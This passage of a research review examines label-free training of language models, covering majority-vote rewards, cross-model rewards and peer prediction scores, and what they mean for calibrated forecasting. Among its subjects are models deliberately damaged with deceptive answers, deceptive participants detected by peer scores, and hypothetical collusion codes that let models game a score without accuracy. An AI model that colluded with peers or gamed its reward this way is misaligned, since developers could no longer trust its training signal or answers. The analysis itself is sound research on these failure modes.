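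The bonus kept right answers among the model's samples but didn't make the model better at finding them. At least one of 32 samples was right 71% of the time with the bonus and 56% without it, but a single answer was right 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it. When a separate model picked the best of the 32 samples, its pick was right 57% of the time with the bonus and 53% without it, compared with 60% for the model before any training. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question in their model, a bonus that treats all answers alike can stop a wrong majority from becoming unanimous but can't change which answer is the most likely.

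*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) replaces the model's own votes with a reward from a second model whose weights never change. The reward is the log probability that the second model gives to the first model's response. This works on open-ended requests, where there is no final answer to vote on. Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two larger language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained version's responses to those of its starting point 52.5% to 71.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

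This is evidence that the responses became more appealing, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate. Some of the improvement came from something other than the second model's knowledge, because the trained model still won 55.8% of the time when the second model's weights were random, compared with 59% to 70% when they were real. Gorbett and Shirazi did not test long training runs, in which they think the model might drift towards whatever the second model predicts most easily.

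Two further remedies depend on knowing some true answers or being able to check answers. Rahman and colleagues got a Llama model to learn from majority votes by first training it on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Solutions without the reasoning didn't help. But the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the model had learned from the truth before it learned from votes. A model trained by He and colleagues checked its own solutions to puzzles where the goal is to find a sum that reaches a given number. Its accuracy kept improving because checking such a sum is much easier than finding one, but nobody can check an estimate of the origin of COVID-19 that way.

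### From single answers to probabilities

A maths problem has one right answer, so a model that can solve it should give that answer every time. But a model forecasting an event with a 70% chance should say "yes" in only about 70% of its samples, so even a modest increase in agreement between samples makes a well-calibrated forecaster overconfident. The collapse that researchers try to avoid in mathematics is therefore a more immediate problem for forecasts.

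These experiments mainly report accuracy, reward and the variety of answers, so they give only indirect evidence about calibration. The most useful figures come from Wilson and colleagues' short runs. At the start, the share of samples that matched the majority was, on average, nine points higher than the share that were right. This gap grew to 15 points with majority-vote training but stayed at nine or ten with training on true answers. The growth shows that agreement was rising faster than accuracy, though the gap doesn't measure calibration, because even a calibrated model would have some gap. Most of the runs also used GRPO, which Bereket and Leskovec found makes forecasts overconfident even when the reward comes from real outcomes.

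Liu compared agreement among different models with agreement among repeated samples from one model as measures of confidence, without training on either. On one set of 30 competition problems, the panel of different models was more accurate, but agreement among the repeated samples better separated right decisions from wrong ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUC. If this holds more widely, the peers that provide the best answers may not provide the best confidence estimates.

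Collapse would also be harder to notice in forecasting. A model that answers 0 to every science question gets almost all of them wrong, so a few questions with known answers would reveal the problem. But a model that answers "no" to every forecasting question is usually right if the events are rare. To see that it has stopped forecasting, a developer would have to look at its Brier score or check whether its answers still vary with the evidence.

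The remedies for collapse were not designed to preserve probabilities. Excluding the final answer from the update could work for a model that reasons its way to a number, but a network that outputs a probability directly has no reasoning left to train. Hwang and Hwang's theory predicts that a model given a bonus for rare answers will settle at the same kind of in-between state whether it started out undecided or nearly certain. How often it outputs "yes" would then depend on the size of the bonus as well as on the evidence.

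Rewarding a model with a second model's log probability for its answer has a similar flaw to giving one point for each right answer, because the model maximizes its reward by always giving the most likely answer. If the second model gives "yes" a 70% chance, the first learns to say "yes" every time. Training the first model to predict the second model's answers, with the ordinary log score, would have taught it to give "yes" a 70% chance, but Gorbett and Shirazi's reward instead scores the first model's answers using the second model's probabilities.

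Wilson and colleagues' account of why wrong votes can be harmless is the most relevant to forecasting, because it also identifies when they do harm. Slips in unrelated maths problems have little in common, but forecasting errors are often in the same direction, as when both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. If a model has a tendency like that, its majority votes will be wrong in the same way on many questions, and a larger batch won't cancel the error. Wilson and colleagues expect true labels to have the greatest advantage in subjects with widely shared misconceptions.

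## Do scores designed for strategic agents make safer training targets?

Most of these experiments rewarded plain agreement, which people can earn by all giving the same answer. Economists designed peer prediction to remove that incentive. Training leads networks to the same shortcuts without any strategy, so a score that stops rewarding those shortcuts in people might do the same for networks. This is the best reason to think incentive compatibility matters again once a score becomes a training target. The argument holds for the crudest shortcuts, such as answering "0" to everything, but not for mistakes that the models share.

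### Why a constant answer earns nothing

The log-ratio score is positive when an answer makes a peer's answer less surprising. If a model answers "0" to every question, its answer says nothing about any particular one, so the peer's answer is equally surprising with or without it:

log P(peer's answer | "0") − log P(peer's answer) = 0.

The score, averaged over many questions, equals the mutual information between the two models' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Qiu and colleagues' proof that honest answers get the highest average score uses the standard result that altering an answer without learning anything new can never increase its mutual information with something else.

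Take the earlier questions on which "yes" is true 10% of the time and the evidence is right 80% of the time. Suppose a network sometimes answers "no" despite seeing "yes", while its peers report what they see:

| Share of "yes" evidence the network ignores | Output agreement | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.013 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.006 |
| All | 0.74 | 0 |

Training on agreement pushes the network down the table, and training on the log-ratio score pushes it back up.

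This works only if the probabilities in the score are updated as the models' answers change. With the fixed table used earlier, a group that always said "yes" scored 0.392 per question. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the model that supplies the probabilities is given both participants' answers to three other questions before it predicts an answer to a fourth. If all those answers were "0", it would presumably predict another "0" either way, and the score would be close to zero.

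### Restoring a damaged model

Qiu and colleagues also tested the score as a training signal. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive. They computed the scores using probabilities from SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

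The damaged model recovered most of its lost accuracy without seeing any correct answers. It recovered less when a language model judged the answers directly, even though one of the judges had 7 billion parameters.

The experiment applied little optimization pressure, though Qiu and colleagues take its result as a sign that the score is robust to such pressure. They scored the answers before training began, so the model could not search for answers that the score overrates. Only one of the four copies had instructions to deceive, so many of the preferred answers probably came from an undamaged version of the same model. Restoring a model's earlier behavior is much easier than teaching it something new. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama, as one would expect if its peers had no information that it lacked.

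Many of the pairs were probably also in the wrong order. In a separate test with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models took part. Training can tolerate many reversed pairs if the errors are unrelated, as Wilson and colleagues found for wrong majority votes, but at 44%, more pairs would be reversed than correct.

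Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score just measures resemblance to an honest majority. They used models from three developers, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and small scoring models could still tell the two groups apart. The scoring models could also do this for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

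### Models that judge one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, reward models for judging answers. One model proposes an answer, and three judges with about 7 billion parameters each say whether it is right. Each judge's reward is based on determinant mutual information, which multiplies the determinants of two tables of paired reports. With only two possible verdicts, each table is small:

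| | Judge 2 says "right" | Judge 2 says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 says "right" | *a* | *b* |
| Judge 1 says "wrong" | *c* | *d* |

The determinant is *ad* − *bc*. If Judge 1 always says "right", *c* and *d* are zero, so the reward is zero as well.

The method works in batches of eight questions. Over ten rounds, it shifts each judge's probabilities towards the verdicts that raise its reward, then takes a majority vote. It leaves the networks' weights alone, which is why Chen and colleagues call it "training-free". These are the accuracies, in per cent, on two sets of science questions (ARC), a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and GPQA:

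| | Best single judge at the start | Best alternative way of combining judges | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains over other ways of combining the judges reach 11 points, but those methods gave equal votes to two much weaker judges. The gains over the best single judge are one to eight points. On GPQA, every method scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

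Much of the improvement looks like weak judges catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, one judge's accuracy rose from 57% to 86%, while the strongest judge's rose only from 83% to 85%. In Chen and colleagues' results, that strongest judge, a Qwen model, began as the most accurate on three of the four tests, although they describe it as the weakest at the start. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a peer score can help models pool information, but ten rounds are too few to show whether the gains would last.

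The accompanying theorem shows that the judges converge to honest verdicts if they start close to honesty, stay close throughout, and make errors that are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify the independence assumption by noting that the judges run separately, but that isn't enough, because models that run separately can still have learned the same mistake from the same text.

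### Noisy labels as a peer

A similar idea had already reached machine learning through the problem of wrong labels in training data. Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, treat the noisy labels as reports from a peer and the classifier's predictions as the reports to be scored. Their loss is

loss(prediction 1, label 1) − loss(prediction 2, label 3),

where the numbers refer to three different training examples. The subtraction removes the credit for chance agreement, as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism. A classifier that always says "no" therefore gets an average loss of zero.

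Let *u* be the chance that a true "yes" carries the label "no", and *v* the chance that a true "no" carries the label "yes". The average loss against a noisy label is

(1 − *u* − *v*) × loss against the truth + *u* × loss against "no" + *v* × loss against "yes".

The last two terms don't depend on the true answer, so they are the same on average for matched and mismatched examples, and the subtraction cancels them. This leaves the peer loss from clean labels, multiplied by 1 − *u* − *v*. The noise weakens the signal but doesn't change which classifier is best, and training doesn't require knowing *u* or *v*.

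For example, suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, *u* is 40% and *v* is 10%. When the evidence makes "yes" 60% likely, the label is "yes" only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the time, so ordinary training teaches the classifier to predict "no". But only 35% of all labels are "yes". Peer loss rewards the classifier for predicting "yes" when a "yes" label is more likely than average, so here it learns to predict "yes".

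Liu and Guo flipped 40% of the labels in the Splice dataset. A network trained with peer loss was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for one trained with the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, the gain was smaller, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In one test on a dataset with unequal classes, peer loss did worse than a loss based on determinant mutual information, reaching 67% compared with 86%.

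These networks became far more accurate than their labels because the researchers had flipped the labels at random. The cancellation requires *u* and *v* to be the same for every kind of question, and a popular misconception violates this condition.

Peer loss is also a poor way to train a forecaster. Let *a* be the share of "yes" labels on a certain kind of question, *b* the share overall and *q* the network's forecast. With the Brier score as the loss, the expected peer loss is proportional to

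(*a* − *b*)(1 − 2*q*).

This is linear in *q*, so the best forecast is 100% when *a* is above *b* and 0% when it is below. The squared term that made honest probabilities optimal has cancelled along with the noise. That is harmless for Liu and Guo, who want yes-or-no classifiers, but a world model trained this way would lose its calibration.

### When all the models move together

The incentive theorems are about what one participant gains by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs the same. But copies of one network all change at once, and separate models may gradually become more alike if they train on one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

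A peer score can fail even when a model's answers depend on the question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade essays and can see at a glance how long each one is. If they all grade by length, they agree perfectly without reading anything. The paper proves that no peer score designed without knowledge of the signals' statistics can guarantee that honest grading scores higher than grading by length. The designer sees only the reports, and in some classes the students' length-based grades will predict one another at least as well as their honest grades would.

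The equivalent for language models would be to answer according to an irrelevant feature of the question, such as "yes" if it has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. If two models both do this and half the questions have an even number of words, each model's answer completely reveals the other's, and the log-ratio score is log 2, or 0.69 per question. Honest models in the running example score 0.013, about one-fiftieth as much, and models that always give the same answer score zero.

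None of the experiments above reports such a code, and a single model would score lower if it adopted one while its peers stayed honest. But a code could develop from similarities that models already share, since Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that different models react to random strings in similar ways. Qiu and colleagues' score also covers the whole written answer, usually hundreds of words of reasoning, so shared habits of wording could raise it without making any conclusion more accurate.

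*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also lets the reference change. Two or more models answer in turn, in an order that changes each epoch, and the last response serves as the group's combined answer. The log-ratio between each earlier response and the combined answer determines how much weight that response gets in training. The reference therefore follows the models whether they improve or drift together.

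Feng and colleagues proved convergence under correlated agreement for learners that base each change only on the total reward each strategy has earned so far, and that eventually settle on the best strategy. Multiplicative weights, which repeatedly increases the probability of strategies that have earned high rewards, is an example if its learning rate stays fixed. These learners are very different from a network whose weights affect its answers to thousands of questions at once.

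A group could also earn the full reward by reversing every answer. In Chen and colleagues' method, if one judge reverses all its verdicts, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same, so their proof of honesty makes an exception for this case. But gradual training is unlikely to reach full reversal from a good start. Two models that are right 80% of the time would have to pass through 50%, where their answers are unrelated and the score is zero, before reaching 20%, where the score returns to its original value.

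### Reversing only some of the answers

A reversal on a minority of questions is much easier to reach. Suppose that 20% of questions involve a popular misconception and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. The peers are right on 90% of ordinary questions and 5% of misconceptions. One model follows the evidence everywhere, and another has learned the peers' errors:

| | Follows the evidence | Follows the peers |
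|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary questions | 90% | 90% |
| Right on misconceptions | 95% | 5% |
| Right overall | 91% | 73% |
| Log-ratio score, misconceptions not recognised | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Log-ratio score, misconceptions recognised | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the scoring model can't distinguish questions that involve a misconception from those that don't, the less accurate model scores four times as high. Each step from the evidence towards the popular answer raises the score.

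Qiu and colleagues, however, argue that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, so a well-informed answer should help to predict even a mistaken one. The last row of the table shows the best case for this argument, a scoring model that recognises every misconception. Given the right answer, this model can predict that the peer will say the opposite. But the popular error predicts the peer just as well, so the two answers score the same, and training would not favour the truth on these questions even with an ideal scoring model.

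In practice the scoring model may be closer to the fourth row, especially if it is as small as SmolLM. This would fit the negative correlation between score and accuracy that Qiu and colleagues found in general knowledge.

### Checking some of the answers

An organiser can break the tie by checking a few answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two schemes in which a teacher marks a random share of the essays and rewards students for agreeing with the teacher's marks. On the remaining essays, one scheme uses a peer score and the other gives everyone a fixed reward. They prove that none of the peer scores they examined, which included nearly all those that work without prior knowledge of the signals, reduces the number of checks needed.

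Suppose good and bad essays are equally common, and a student who reads carefully judges 80% of them correctly. Reading costs her effort worth 0.03 points. Grading by length costs nothing and says nothing about quality. If the score is the agreement rate minus the 50% expected by chance, a check is worth 0.3 points to a careful student and nothing to a lazy one. With fixed pay for unchecked essays, careful reading is worthwhile if

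0.3*p* > 0.03,

where *p* is the chance of a check, so the teacher must mark just over 10% of the essays.

With a peer score, careful students agree with one another 68% of the time and earn 0.18 on an unchecked essay, while a class that grades by length earns 0.5. For honesty to pay the class more, *p* must satisfy

0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.03 > 0.5(1 − *p*).

The teacher would have to mark more than 56%. The peer score makes things worse because the checks must first outweigh the reward for grading by length.

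A network learns nothing from a fixed payment, so the better scheme amounts to ordinary training on the checked questions alone. The theorem doesn't give developers a reason to discard the peers' answers, because it concerns the cost of motivating people to read, and a network needs no motivation. Liu and Guo's networks also learned a lot from labels that nobody had checked. But rewarding agreement on unchecked questions can pull a network away from what it learns from the checked ones.

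The students also have to believe that any essay might be checked. Nobody can check the origin of COVID-19, so checks on other questions help only if what the network learns from them carries over to questions like this one. One possible compromise is a hierarchy that Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed in 2015. Teachers check a top layer of students, who then serve as the reference for the layer below. For models, this would mean training one on known answers and then freezing it as a peer for the next, so that at least the reference doesn't change while the next model trains.

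### Fitting a fixed record

LawZero's approach would constrain the predictor with a whole fixed dataset instead of scattered checks. Bengio and colleagues would train it to reach the Bayesian posterior by removing inconsistencies between its probabilities, its starting assumptions and the dataset. Only the posterior would have zero loss, whereas any shared forecast has zero loss when models train to match one another. The paper requires the loss to have this property but doesn't supply a finished loss.

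In one suggested design, the first part of the loss fits explanations to the records. The second part trains predictions about the future from those explanations, and a block prevents this training from changing the explanations.

The data would include other people's opinions as records to explain, not as answers to match. Suppose three experts, each right 80% of the time, all say that a claim is true, and the claim started at 50%. If they reached their views independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If they all repeated one source, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A predictor that does not have evidence of which happened must average over both explanations, which gives 86% if it initially assigned them equal probability.

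More data, such as the experts' correspondence, could settle whether they copied. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computing power, the predictor would approach the ideal answer on anything the records show or logically imply. This requires additional data to keep providing information about the underlying causes. For predictions about the future, the design also assumes that later events follow mechanisms already at work in the past.

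The truth of some statements, such as those about a person's private intentions, may never be observed or deduced. For these, the data determine only a probability. The dataset and the starting assumptions fix that posterior probability exactly, even if nobody can ever check it. The training target is therefore unique, whereas the target of a peer score changes when the peers change their reports.

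The target still depends on the starting assumptions. If the experts' correspondence never turns up, a predictor that initially gave copying a 90% chance would arrive at 81%, and one that initially gave it a 10% chance would arrive at 95%. Both results would be consistent with the same records.

The relabelling problem can return if the meaning of an unobserved statement drifts from "the drug works" towards "experts say that the drug works". Bengio and colleagues extend their earlier argument against such drift. They argue that a distorted meaning would also have to fit measurements, translations and contradictions, which would require a longer and therefore less probable explanation. This argument is weaker where nearly all the records are opinions.

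They suggest testing for this by asking about the same claim in both syntaxes, once as a fact and once as something people say. Popular errors with known answers would be the most useful test cases, because a predictor that distinguishes the two meanings should give clearly different probabilities for the two versions of such a claim.
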